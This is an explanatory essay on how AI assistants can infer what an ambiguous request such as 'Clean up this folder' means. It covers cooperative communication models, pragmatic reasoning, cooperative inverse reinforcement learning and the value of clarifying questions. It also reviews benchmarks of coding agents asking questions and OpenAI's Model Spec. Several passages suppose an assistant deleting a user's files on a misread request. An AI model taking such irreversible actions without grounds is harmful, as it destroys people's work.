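With uniform priors, only one plan avoids the zeros, and it matches each piece of data to one hypothesis. If the learner has 0.1 instead of 0 in the bottom left corner, it infers the right hypothesis only 41% of the time at λ = 1. Even an error of 0.001 reduces success from 100% to 76%. A learner can therefore misunderstand an instruction much more often if it considers a meaning possible that the speaker considers impossible.

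Large values of λ make disagreements worse. In the same example, success falls to 32% at λ = 2 (the paper prints 25%, but its matrix gives 32%) and approaches zero as λ grows. Wang and colleagues prove that, with uniform priors, the plan concentrates on the one-to-one matchings for which the product of the entries of *M* is largest. If two agents disagree even slightly about which matching that is, they end up with incompatible codes. Suppose a person judges that "tidy" fits sorting 2% better than "clean" does, and that "clean" fits deletion 2% better, while the assistant judges the opposite. At λ = 1 the assistant guesses right half the time, no better than chance. At λ = 100 it is right only 21% of the time, although it would be right 79% of the time if the two agreed.

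The simulations compare full scaling with a single round. For each plotted point, Wang and colleagues drew a million random cases, with λ = 1 and matrices in which most entries were close to zero. They then raised a random 3% of the entries in one agent's copy of *M*, each by up to the size of the largest entry. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, full scaling held up better than one round as the changes grew. Its advantage was greater for larger matrices, up to 400 rows and columns, and when entries were altered than when they were not. In a separate test, they altered 30% of the entries and varied λ from 0.1 to 40. The loss from the alterations increased with λ.

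These results favour deep reasoning, but both agents in the simulations reason to the same depth. In the folder example, the cooperative index falls from 1 to 0.61 if the person chooses at random among the fitting instructions and the assistant assumes full recursion, though this is still better than the 0.45 for a literal assistant. The random matrices also have little in common with a real language, where errors probably cluster around particular words.

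### What the recursion optimises

Rate–distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, studies how to compress messages when some error is tolerable. A source produces *x*, and a compression scheme represents it by *y*. The distortion *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how bad that representation is. The rate is the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*). For a given limit *R* on the rate, the problem is

$$\min_{P(y\mid x)} \ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Y)\le R.$$

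For example, a photograph loses more detail when it is compressed into a smaller file. Wang and colleagues treat hypotheses as the source, data as the compressed version and communication cost as the distortion. They replace the limit with a penalty of *I*/λ, which gives entropic transport because both sets of totals are fixed. Ordinary rate–distortion theory leaves the totals for *y* free, so a speaker may stop using some words. That seems more realistic for instructions, since people don't have to make a fixed number of vague requests.

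Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, analyse the RSA model when the reasoning continues for many rounds. They show that each update of the speaker *S* or the listener *L* raises, or at least does not lower,

$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha[S,L] = H_S(U\mid M) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\log L(M\mid U) - C(U)\bigr].$$

In this formula, *M* is the speaker's meaning and *U* is the utterance. The expectation is the usefulness of the communication, and *H<sub>S</sub>*(*U* | *M*) measures how unpredictable the speaker's words are for a given meaning. Other researchers had conjectured that usefulness itself always improves with more rounds. Zaslavsky and colleagues disprove this with an example in which usefulness rises at α = 1.2 but falls at α = 0.9.

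Cross-product ratios explain why α = 1 is the dividing line. The listener's update leaves them unchanged, while the speaker's update raises them to the power α. Three rounds at α = 2, for example, raise the original ratios to the eighth power. When α is above 1, small differences in meaning grow until each word becomes specific, and when α is below 1, they fade until the words convey nothing. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that the best solution switches from uninformative to fully informative at α = 1 if there are as many words as meanings, all meanings are equally likely, all words cost the same, and each word fits each meaning at least slightly. Sinkhorn scaling applies the power λ only once, so Wang and colleagues' framework covers a single round of the RSA model at any α, but many rounds only at α = 1, a limit that Zaslavsky and colleagues also point out.

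The entropy term in 𝒢 has an odd side effect, because it rewards speakers for using words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues correct this by penalising mutual information instead, as in rate–distortion theory. The speaker's rule becomes

$$S_t(u\mid m) \propto S_{t-1}(u)\,\exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L_{t-1}(m\mid u) - C(u)]\bigr),$$

where *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*u*) is how often the speaker used the utterance overall in the previous round. This has the same form as the weighted softmax from the model of costly information. To compare the rules, they added the word "friend", which fits every person in a set of pictures. At α = 0.5, where effort matters most, the original speaker used all the words almost equally often, whereas the corrected speaker always said "friend". The corrected version seems closer to how a hurried user types, with one vague phrase for everything.

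### Evidence from people

Wang and colleagues compare their theory with data from one experiment by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Three apples lie on a table, and a speaker says that some of them are red. Listeners bet on how many are red, and they mostly bet against three, since the speaker could have said "all". Both full scaling and the one-round model reproduce this. To fit the bets, full scaling needs a prior in which each apple is red with probability 0.82, whatever the value of λ. The one-round model needs a probability of 0.62 and λ = 3.4.

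This is very little evidence. The human data are average bets for a few words, which Wang and colleagues read off a published graph, and they report no measure of how well either model fits. The two priors imply different expectations, about 2.5 red apples against 1.9. Asking the listeners what they expected could have helped to distinguish between the models.

Their other comparison concerns numerals. If "two" literally means "at least two", then "two of the apples are red" is also true when all three are. Full scaling gives each numeral an exact meaning and reaches a cooperative index of 1, while one round reaches 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider the exact reading closer to human behaviour. But the index comes from a simulation, and full scaling would produce exact readings whether people reach them by reasoning or have simply learned that "two" means exactly two.

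Zaslavsky and colleagues' data suggest that people's reasoning is shallower than full recursion. In an online experiment by Adam Vogel and colleagues, participants saw pictures of characters with different accessories and had to guess which one a speaker meant by a single word. One character had glasses and a moustache, and another had glasses and the only hat. A speaker who meant the second could have said "hat", so "glasses" probably meant the first. The original RSA model matched the participants best after one round of recursion, with a correlation of 0.98, and the corrected version after five, with 0.97. For almost every setting of α, the fit improved for a few rounds and then got worse. This counts against having an assistant assume full recursion, even if full recursion would be the better code.

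A larger dataset comes from a game in which one player describes one of three colours and the other picks it out. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, trained a model of literal colour meanings on about 18,000 rounds and then let it optimise 𝒢 without further human examples. This made it a better listener. It chose the right colour in 87.4% of test rounds, compared with 83.4% for the literal model and 85.7% for a model trained to imitate people in context. As a speaker, however, it matched human descriptions less often than the literal model did. For one greyish colour that the human player called "gray", a version that used the RSA updates said "blue", which set the colour further apart from the alternatives.

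### Learning a goal by working together

An assistant also acts while it is still learning what the person wants, and those actions have consequences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both share a prior over a parameter θ that determines the reward, but only the human knows its value. Both receive the human's reward. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches somebody act and infers the reward that would make those actions optimal. The cooperative game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the reward has no term for either.

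In one of their examples, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, a robot that expects people to choose whatever is worth most immediately will infer that they clearly prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Counting the robot's items too, making two staples is as good as making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, so the human should make one of each whenever θ lies between these values (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

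Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot can base its decisions on the current situation and its beliefs about θ, without remembering the full history. This reduces the search for the best pair of strategies to a single-agent planning problem, which is much easier than the general two-agent problem but often still hard. The reduction assumes that the human and robot can agree on a complete strategy before the human learns θ, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person in this way.

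Fisac and colleagues replace the perfectly coordinated human with a noisy one. The person chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the best result the team can expect after that action and β measures how rational the person is. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But *Q* depends on what the robot will believe next, so the person's choice and the robot's interpretation have to be solved together.

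They tested this in simulated kitchens, where a robot helps to prepare a meal without knowing the recipe. In one case the robot wrongly expects a salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach, and the robot concludes that they must want soup. With four possible recipes, the rates of success were:

| Simulated human | Human acts as if the robot knew the goal | Human and robot reason about each other |
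|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the simulated people in the last column behave exactly as the robot assumes, whereas real cooks may pause because they are tired. Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that several solutions can exist. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or blue object, the reverse code works as well as the obvious one, provided both sides expect it. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the choice between such codes has to come from *M*. If both buttons fit both objects equally well, the Sinkhorn plan is uniform and pressing a button conveys nothing about which object the person wants.

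### Cooperation, shared assumptions and missing hypotheses

All of these models assume that people choose words or actions to help the other side understand. Someone who wants to destroy evidence has a reason to ask for free disk space instead, and an assistant that assumes cooperation would believe them. People probably break the assumption more often through haste than through deceit. In the folder example, both one round and full recursion lead the assistant to sort when it reads "Clean up this folder". But in the population described earlier, sorting satisfies only 30% of the people who type those words, while deletion would satisfy 70%. Records of what people want when they use a phrase are therefore more useful than a theory of what they should have meant.

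Agents also have to share assumptions about how deeply each of them reasons. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) offers a way to relax this requirement. It shows that the RSA model can stop after any number of rounds and still return an answer, so an observer can treat the depth as a budget that varies between people. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) considers partners who reason to different depths, and notes that the step that takes the most computation is comparing a message with every other message the speaker could have sent. For an assistant that accepts free text, the list of possible messages is practically endless. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) replaces the recursion with an equilibrium in which both sides stay close to default policies, which should limit how far a word can drift from its ordinary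 use.

A conversation can repair some misunderstandings, for example through clarifying questions. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (2025) extends the RSA model to multi-turn dialogues in which both sides have private information, using an objective adapted from rate–distortion theory. This model suits the folder case, where the person knows what they want and the assistant knows what is in the folder.

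The most direct extension of the transport theory, *Generalized Belief Transport* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2023), addresses hypotheses missing from the learner's list by replacing the fixed totals with penalties, as in unbalanced transport. A learner that must match its prior over hypotheses but ignores how often each piece of data occurs is an ordinary Bayesian. A learner that must match both totals is the cooperative learner of the original theory, and intermediate penalties give learners in between.

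When none of the listed hypotheses is true, the Bayesian learner settles on the one that fits the data best, whereas the cooperative learner, if it knows how often each piece of data occurs, reshapes one of its hypotheses to match the data exactly. The prior on each hypothesis is the probability that it will be the one reshaped. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no human participants.

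This kind of learning could be risky in an assistant. Suppose a user keeps asking for help finding a lost file, an intention that is not among T, S and D. With the priors 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the cooperative learner has a 40% chance of storing that user's way of phrasing requests under T. It would then predict the user's words perfectly, but if the designer had linked T to deletion, it would respond by deleting files.

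## What ambiguity costs and when to ask

A planner who knows each person's intention can choose any coupling of intentions and behaviours, but an assistant that reads only "Clean up this folder" has to treat everyone who types it alike. The cost of the ambiguity is the gap between what the two can achieve.

### What the words alone allow

Let *Z* stand for everything the assistant observes before it acts, including the words, the files and any earlier messages. Once *Z* is given, its behaviour *Y* has to be independent of the intention *X*:

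$$P(x,y\mid z) = P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z).$$

The largest share of people it can satisfy is therefore

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\max_y \sum_{x:\,(x,y)\in\Gamma} P(x\mid z).$$

In the folder example, this equals 1 if *Z* reveals the intention, because every intention has an acceptable behaviour. If everybody types the same words and the assistant sees nothing else, it falls to 0.7, which the assistant achieves by always deleting the temporary files.

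Without more information, no improvement in the assistant's reasoning would recover the remaining 0.3, so 70% can be a perfect score on such requests. The test on groups of intentions is misleading here. An assistant that samples behaviours with the shares 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 passes it but satisfies only half the people, while one that always deletes fails it on S by 0.3. A benchmark with one reference answer can be just as unfair. If the reference is "sort the files", the best guesser scores zero.

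### Choosing at random

For a single request, an assistant never gains by choosing at random. Deletion satisfies the person with probability 0.7, and sorting and archiving with probability 0.3 each. If the assistant randomises, its chance of satisfying the person is a weighted average of these probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.7. The same argument applies if the assistant aims to maximise expected surplus instead of the probability of acceptance.

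Variety can help when the assistant has other aims. Suppose the same person sends the same request every week and complains if the result is wrong. The assistant can delete the first time and switch to sorting after a complaint, since only people with S object to deletion. Everybody is then satisfied from the second week on, without any randomising. Variety also helps if the assistant can offer two plans and let the person pick, because sorting and deletion together cover all three intentions. If the assistant instead draws two plans independently, using the shares 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 as probabilities, the two plans include an acceptable one for only 73% of people, barely more than deletion alone.

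Fairness is a better argument for choosing at random. Always deleting fails the same 30% of people. A coin toss between sorting and deleting gives everybody a 50% chance of an acceptable result, which is the best chance an assistant can guarantee to all three groups, but it lowers the overall share of people satisfied from 70% to 50%. A coin toss also helps if the designer doesn't trust the survey. If everyone who typed the words turned out to want sorting, it would still satisfy half of them, while always deleting would satisfy nobody. A developer may have other reasons to train a model for varied outputs, but they hardly justify risking a particular person's files on a random choice.

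### How much the assistant has to learn

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying the intention in the folder example takes

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p_x \log_2 p_x \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

on average. With yes-or-no questions, the assistant could ask whether the person specifically wants the temporary files gone and, if not, whether they want sorting. This takes 1.6 questions on average.

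Choosing an acceptable behaviour takes less. Everybody with S must get sorting and nobody else may get it, so the behaviour has to depend on whether the person has S. That distinction is worth 0.88 bits, the entropy of a 30:70 split. If everybody else gets deletion, the behaviour depends on nothing more, and the minimum is

$$\min_{\pi \text{ on } \Gamma} I(X;Y) = H(0.3,\,0.7) \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

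which is the lowest rate at zero distortion in the language of rate–distortion theory. A single question is enough: "Do you want the files in subfolders?"

The many-to-many structure saves 0.69 bits here because deletion satisfies both T and D, so the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart. The saving is probably much larger for ordinary requests. People who ask for a summary of a report may have thousands of slightly different wishes, and one decent summary would satisfy most of them.

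Fixing the behaviour shares at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 loses much of this saving. The assistant must then archive in 20% of cases, and only for people with D, so it has to identify some of them. The zero-cost table is the only coupling that does this without a failure. Its behaviours have an entropy of 1.49 bits, of which 0.28 remain once the intention is known, so the behaviour has to carry about 1.21 bits about the intention. One way to meet the quota is to ask everybody about sorting and then ask two thirds of those who say no whether they specifically want the temporary files gone. This averages 1.47 questions per request instead of one, without giving anyone a better result.

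### When one mistake is worse than another

Acceptance counts all failures equally, even though a deleted file may be gone for good while an unsorted folder is only a nuisance. Suppose an acceptable result is worth 1, deleting temporary files for somebody who wanted sorting is worth −*L*, perhaps because one of them held unsaved work, and every other mistake is worth 0. Deletion is worth 0.7 − 0.3*L* on average, and sorting is worth 0.3. Sorting is therefore the better guess when *L* is above 4/3, even though it leaves 70% of people without what they wanted.

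The threshold depends on how likely S is. If the person has S with probability *s*, deletion beats sorting only when

$$(1-s) - sL > s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s < \frac{1}{2+L}.$$

At *L* = 8, anything above a 10% chance that the person wants sorting makes deletion the worse choice.

Worst-case reasoning leads to an odd policy here. To maximise the lowest expected score across intentions, a designer would have the assistant delete with probability 1/(2 + *L*) and sort otherwise. At *L* = 8, it would delete one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1 whatever the person wanted. A cautious engineer would probably not choose this policy, because people with S would occasionally suffer a serious loss so that people with T could occasionally get what they want.

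A more practical remedy is to make *L* smaller. If the assistant moves the files to a recycle bin, a mistake takes the person a minute to undo, and deletion may become the best guess again. A behaviour that suits everybody would be better still, because the assistant would then need no information about the intention. Sorting the folder and moving the temporary files to the bin might suit everybody, if people who only wanted sorting don't mind.

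### What a question is worth

Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the value of behaviour *y* to somebody with intention *x*, including any harm. The value of a question is the expected value of the best behaviour after the answer *a*, minus the value of the best behaviour without it:

$$V = \sum_a P(a)\,\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(X,y)\mid a] \;-\; \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(X,y)].$$

The assistant should ask if *V* is greater than *c*, the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and any delay. *V* is never negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer, but it is zero if no answer would improve the choice of behaviour. For the folder, with truthful answers:

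| Question | Bits | *V* at *L* = 0 | *V* at *L* = 1 | *V* at *L* ≥ 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want the files in subfolders? | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Do you specifically want the temporary files gone? | 0.97 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Are you trying to free disk space? | 0.88 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The question about temporary files provides the most information, but it is useless when all mistakes are equally bad, so an assistant that chose questions by the number of bits would ask the wrong one. If the answer is yes, the assistant deletes, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is no, the person is equally likely to have S or D, and no behaviour serves both.

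The values stop rising at *L* = 4/3 because from there on the assistant wouldn't delete without asking, so increasing *L* further has no effect. Below that point, while deletion is still the best guess, the question about sorting is worth *s*(1 + *L*). A rare misunderstanding therefore justifies a question when *s*(1 + *L*) is at least as large as the penalty for asking. If that penalty is 0.1, a harmless misunderstanding (*L* = 0) has to be at least 10% likely to justify a question, while one with *L* = 9 only has to be 1% likely.

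Real answers are less reliable than this assumes. Suppose that one answer in ten to the question about sorting is wrong. When *L* is above 12, the assistant should then archive rather than delete even if the person answers no, because the few people who answered carelessly would lose too much. Each question takes a few seconds and may also make later answers less reliable. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

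All these calculations assume the probabilities are known. In practice, the assistant has to estimate *s* and *L* from a short message and any files it can see, and it may not realise it needs to estimate them.

### Noticing that something is missing

The most detailed test of whether models notice comes from Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*. They took 500 real software issues from a benchmark in which human annotators had judged the descriptions sufficient, and had a language model rewrite each one as a vague summary. Coding agents then received either the full issue or the summary, with permission to ask questions. A neutral prompt told them that they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told them that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked within its first three turns:

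| Model | Neutral prompt, vague issue | Neutral prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, vague issue | Strong prompt, full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly every issue, including those that needed no clarification, and made Deepseek almost stop asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves fully described issues about as well as Sonnet 4, so skill at the task doesn't guarantee that a model will notice missing information. Only the two Sonnet models distinguished vague issues from fully described ones well, and Sonnet 3.5 did best with a prompt of intermediate strength.

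Real requests may be harder to judge than these summaries. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real issues annotators had marked as underspecified contained more code snippets, error messages and links than the summaries did. A model has less warning that something essential is missing when a request looks detailed than when it is obviously thin.

Later models also differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on underspecified office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates aren't necessarily too low, because the tasks come from a collection that includes benign gaps, where the agent succeeds anyway, as well as gaps that lead to failure or to a valid result that nobody wanted. The timing is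 more worrying, since the first question came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Sonnet 4.5's. An agent that has looked around first can ask a better question, but the answer comes too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo, such as deleting files.

Training can improve the decision. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learns to ask based on how valuable the answer would be. On a mix of vague and complete everyday instructions, it asked about 85.6% of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that asked at a similar rate were often much less accurate, because they also asked when they didn't need to. However, a judgement counted as correct if it matched a label for whether the instruction was vague. "Clean up this folder" would count as vague even if everyone who typed it had T or D,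 in which case asking would waste time.

### What the answers add

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured whether questions help. Each agent worked on the summaries with and without questioning a simulated user, a language model that had the full issue and the locations of the files to change. Questions increased the number of issues that agents resolved by up to 74%. With questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while Llama reached 54%. But asking was compulsory, because the models otherwise mostly didn't ask, and the simulated user never got tired or annoyed. Agents that decide for themselves whether to ask would gain less than they did under these favourable conditions.

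The number of questions mattered less than their content. Llama asked 2.6 per issue, many of them too general to be useful, such as whether any workarounds existed. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that the user could not be expected to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success in coding tasks and which questions users can answer, then uses both results to decide what to train the model to ask.

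Asking helps only if the agent can use the answer. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of issues when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't. For Qwen 3 Coder, the figures were 52% and 55%. In its logs, it received the locations and then searched the code for them again. The agents chose when to ask, so these comparisons may partly reflect how hard the issues were.

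In *LHAW* (2026), the benefit of asking varied as much between stronger models. On code repair tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 solved 69% without questions and 91% with them, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% either way. A company that compared the models without allowing questions would therefore have picked Sonnet, even though GPT-5.2 did better when it could ask. The score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. This favours guessing, because an agent can try a different interpretation each time, which it can't do when working on a user's only copy of a folder.

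*LHAW* also reports that models that ask selectively tend to gain more per question. The highest gain per question for any model on any benchmark was Gemini 3 Pro's on the office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of trials. That is not a good reason to prefer it, because an agent that asks only in the most obvious cases will have a high average gain but miss many questions worth more than *c*. The least valuable question an agent asks should be worth more than *c*, and the most valuable one it leaves out should be worth less.

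Huang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of *V* for different gaps. Agents in their 48 computer tasks got no replies, so they estimated the effect of clarification from matching runs with full instructions. Clarifying the goal raised estimated success by 15.3 percentage points, and clarifying the context raised it by 8.1. Most of the improvement came from agents finishing more of the task, and clarification had little effect on how often they violated constraints. Agents used about 17,800 more tokens after clarification when the goal had been missing altogether, since they now had work to do. They used 7,700 fewer when the context had been ambiguous, which partly offsets the burden of asking.

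People could avoid questions by stating every requirement at the start, but models may then follow the requirements less reliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and checked automatically which ones models met when the prompt left some out. Models often guessed the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break a guessed requirement than a stated one. Putting all the requirements into a single prompt made performance worse, because the models struggled to follow so many instructions at once. The theorem that *V* is never negative doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the assistant can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

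### OpenAI's rules for unclear requests

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tries to set a policy for handling ambiguous requests. The October 2025 version illustrates a misunderstood task with an example close to the folder problem, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. When the intention is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask as appropriate. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and it should not ask trivial questions. When it acts for someone whose goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding.

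Most of this fits the calculations above. A robust answer is a behaviour that is acceptable under every likely intention, which makes the question unnecessary. The average, reasonable person supplies the shares of the intentions. But the advice on irreversible costs is more cautious than maximising *U*. Taken literally, it would rule out deletion in the folder example for any positive *L* that can't be undone, even at *L* = 0.1, where deletion is worth 0.67 and sorting only 0.3.

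Another example in the same document shows that a clear instruction can also justify a question. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user's intention is hardly in doubt, but the assistant might misjudge which newsletters they read. The assistant also doesn't archive the emails without asking, since that would fail a user who wanted them deleted.

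OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover all the plausible readings of an ambiguous request if possible, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check when it expects that the person might not endorse a request on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of what somebody would decide as a decision they have made. Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could before, so a person tired of confirmations may switch them off.

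KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example from the new version of the Model Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The rule *s*(1 + *L*) shows why asking makes sense. If one change in a hundred is fraudulent and a payment to a criminal costs fifty times what a punctual payment is worth, asking is worth 0.51 of a punctual payment, far more than the moment it takes to answer. Memory of earlier conversations can make some questions unnecessary, but under the new version the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, someone who wanted their files sorted last month may need disk space today.

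Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The invoice is arguably one of them, since almost any estimate of the risk would justify asking a question. The decision is harder when the folder contains temporary files that the assistant could restore with some effort, and the user has already answered two questions and sounds impatient. Whether to ask a third then depends on *L* and *c*, and the assistant has to guess both.

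## Inferring what people want from what they accept

Most of the calculations so far used a given cost or surplus to determine which behaviours people should get. In value learning, the system has to find out the surplus. Inverse optimal transport starts from an observed coupling and infers the surpluses that would make it optimal.

Suppose an assistant offers its users two plans for a messy folder, deleting the temporary files or sorting everything, and lets them choose. A survey asks each user what they wanted. It matters that the users choose, because a log of the assistant's own choices would mostly reveal the assistant's scores. Two companies run this trial:

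| | Company 1: chose deletion | Company 1: chose sorting | Company 2: chose deletion | Company 2: chose sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted deletion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Wanted sorting | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The same surpluses can explain both tables, even though 80% of the people who wanted sorting chose it at the first company and only half did at the second. The lower share at the second company doesn't necessarily mean that its users care less about sorting.

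### What a coupling determines

In entropic transport, each entry of the coupling is exp((Φ<sub>*xy*</sub> − *u<sub>x</sub>* − *v<sub>y</sub>*)/ε). If we multiply the entries of the two right pairs and divide by those of the two wrong pairs, all the prices cancel:

$$\frac{\pi_{11}\pi_{22}}{\pi_{12}\pi_{21}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Phi_{11}+\Phi_{22}-\Phi_{12}-\Phi_{21}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This is the cross-product ratio, which Sinkhorn scaling leaves unchanged. It is 16 for both companies, so the total surplus of the right pairs exceeds that of the wrong pairs by ε ln 16 ≈ 2.77ε in each.

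Chiu, Wang and Shafto (2022), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport*, prove that a coupling without zeros determines the cross-ratios and nothing else about the costs. To see why, take two tables with the same cross-ratios and divide one by the other, entry by entry. All cross-ratios of the result are 1, which is possible only if every entry is a row factor times a column factor. Here, the second company's table is the first company's with the deletion column multiplied by 1.6 and the sorting column by 0.4. In terms of surpluses, Φ and Φ′ fit the same coupling exactly when

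$$\Phi'_{xy} = \Phi_{xy} + a_x + b_y$$

for some numbers *a<sub>x</sub>* and *b<sub>y</sub>*, because the prices can absorb these terms. With *m* intentions and *n* behaviours, this leaves *m* + *n* − 1 numbers free. (It is one fewer than *m* + *n* because adding a constant to every *a<sub>x</sub>* and subtracting it from every *b<sub>y</sub>* changes nothing.) For the three intentions and three behaviours of the original folder example, a coupling would determine only four of the nine numbers, and those only as multiples of ε.

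### General merit and scarcity

The row term *a<sub>x</sub>* measures how satisfied someone with intention *x* is whatever the assistant does, so it rarely affects what the assistant should do. The column term *b<sub>y</sub>* measures how much better behaviour *y* is for everybody. This matters a great deal, but it affects the coupling in the same way as *v<sub>y</sub>*, the dual variable that enforces the total for that behaviour.

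With ε = 1, at least two stories fit the second company's table. In the first, neither plan is scarce. People who wanted deletion prefer it by 2.77, and people who wanted sorting don't mind which plan they get. In the second, each group prefers its own plan by 1.39, but the company can sort only a fifth of the folders, so people have to wait for sorting. The wait reduces the appeal of sorting by 1.39, so people who wanted sorting are evenly divided. Without a wait, 80% of them would choose sorting in the second story, compared with 50% in the first. A designer who believes the wrong story may delete files for people who would much rather have them sorted.

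*Learning to Match via Inverse Optimal Transport* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2018) develops a method for markets where scarcity distorts choices. Any number of people can watch a popular film, but a popular college has a limited number of places, so its enrolment understates how many students want to go there. Inverse transport corrects for this, but it can't recover an option's general merit without further assumptions.

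If nothing limits how often an assistant performs a behaviour, an observer can set every *v<sub>y</sub>* to zero, which leaves only the row terms unknown. In the three-by-three case, the observer then learns six numbers instead of four. Inverse transport is therefore useful mainly when something is scarce, and otherwise an observer learns more from an ordinary model of choice.

### Why mistakes are informative

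These results need a coupling without zeros. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Cost Function for Optimal Transport* that if two pairs both have no mass, an observer can't easily tell which has the higher cost. In the zero-cost table for the folder, nobody with intention T gets sorting or archiving, so we can't tell from the table which they would dislike more. If everybody in the two-plan trial had chosen what they wanted, ordinary transport would imply only that the right pairs have at least as much total surplus as the wrong ones, which would also be true if everybody were indifferent between the plans.

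An observer learns how bad the alternatives are from people who chose something unexpected, so the better an assistant serves its users, the less the observer can learn. Testing the alternatives by harming users, such as by deleting files at random, would be unacceptable. Asking people how much they would mind is safer, though their answers may be less reliable than their choices.

### What more data can and can't do

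If the surpluses stay the same, exact couplings from several companies, or from weekdays and weekends, narrow the set of possible costs no further than one coupling does. New totals change only the prices, and the prices only rescale rows and columns. A result in *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* (Bao, Li and Sun, 2026) implies that this holds for any number of exact couplings with the same underlying cost.

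Extra data do help when couplings are noisy, as real ones are. The sets of costs that fit two different couplings are either identical or parallel, with no cost in common, so even slight noise means that no single cost fits both couplings exactly. Bao and colleagues choose the cost whose predictions have the lowest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from all the observed couplings. This averages out errors in the cross-ratios but leaves the row and column terms as uncertain as before.

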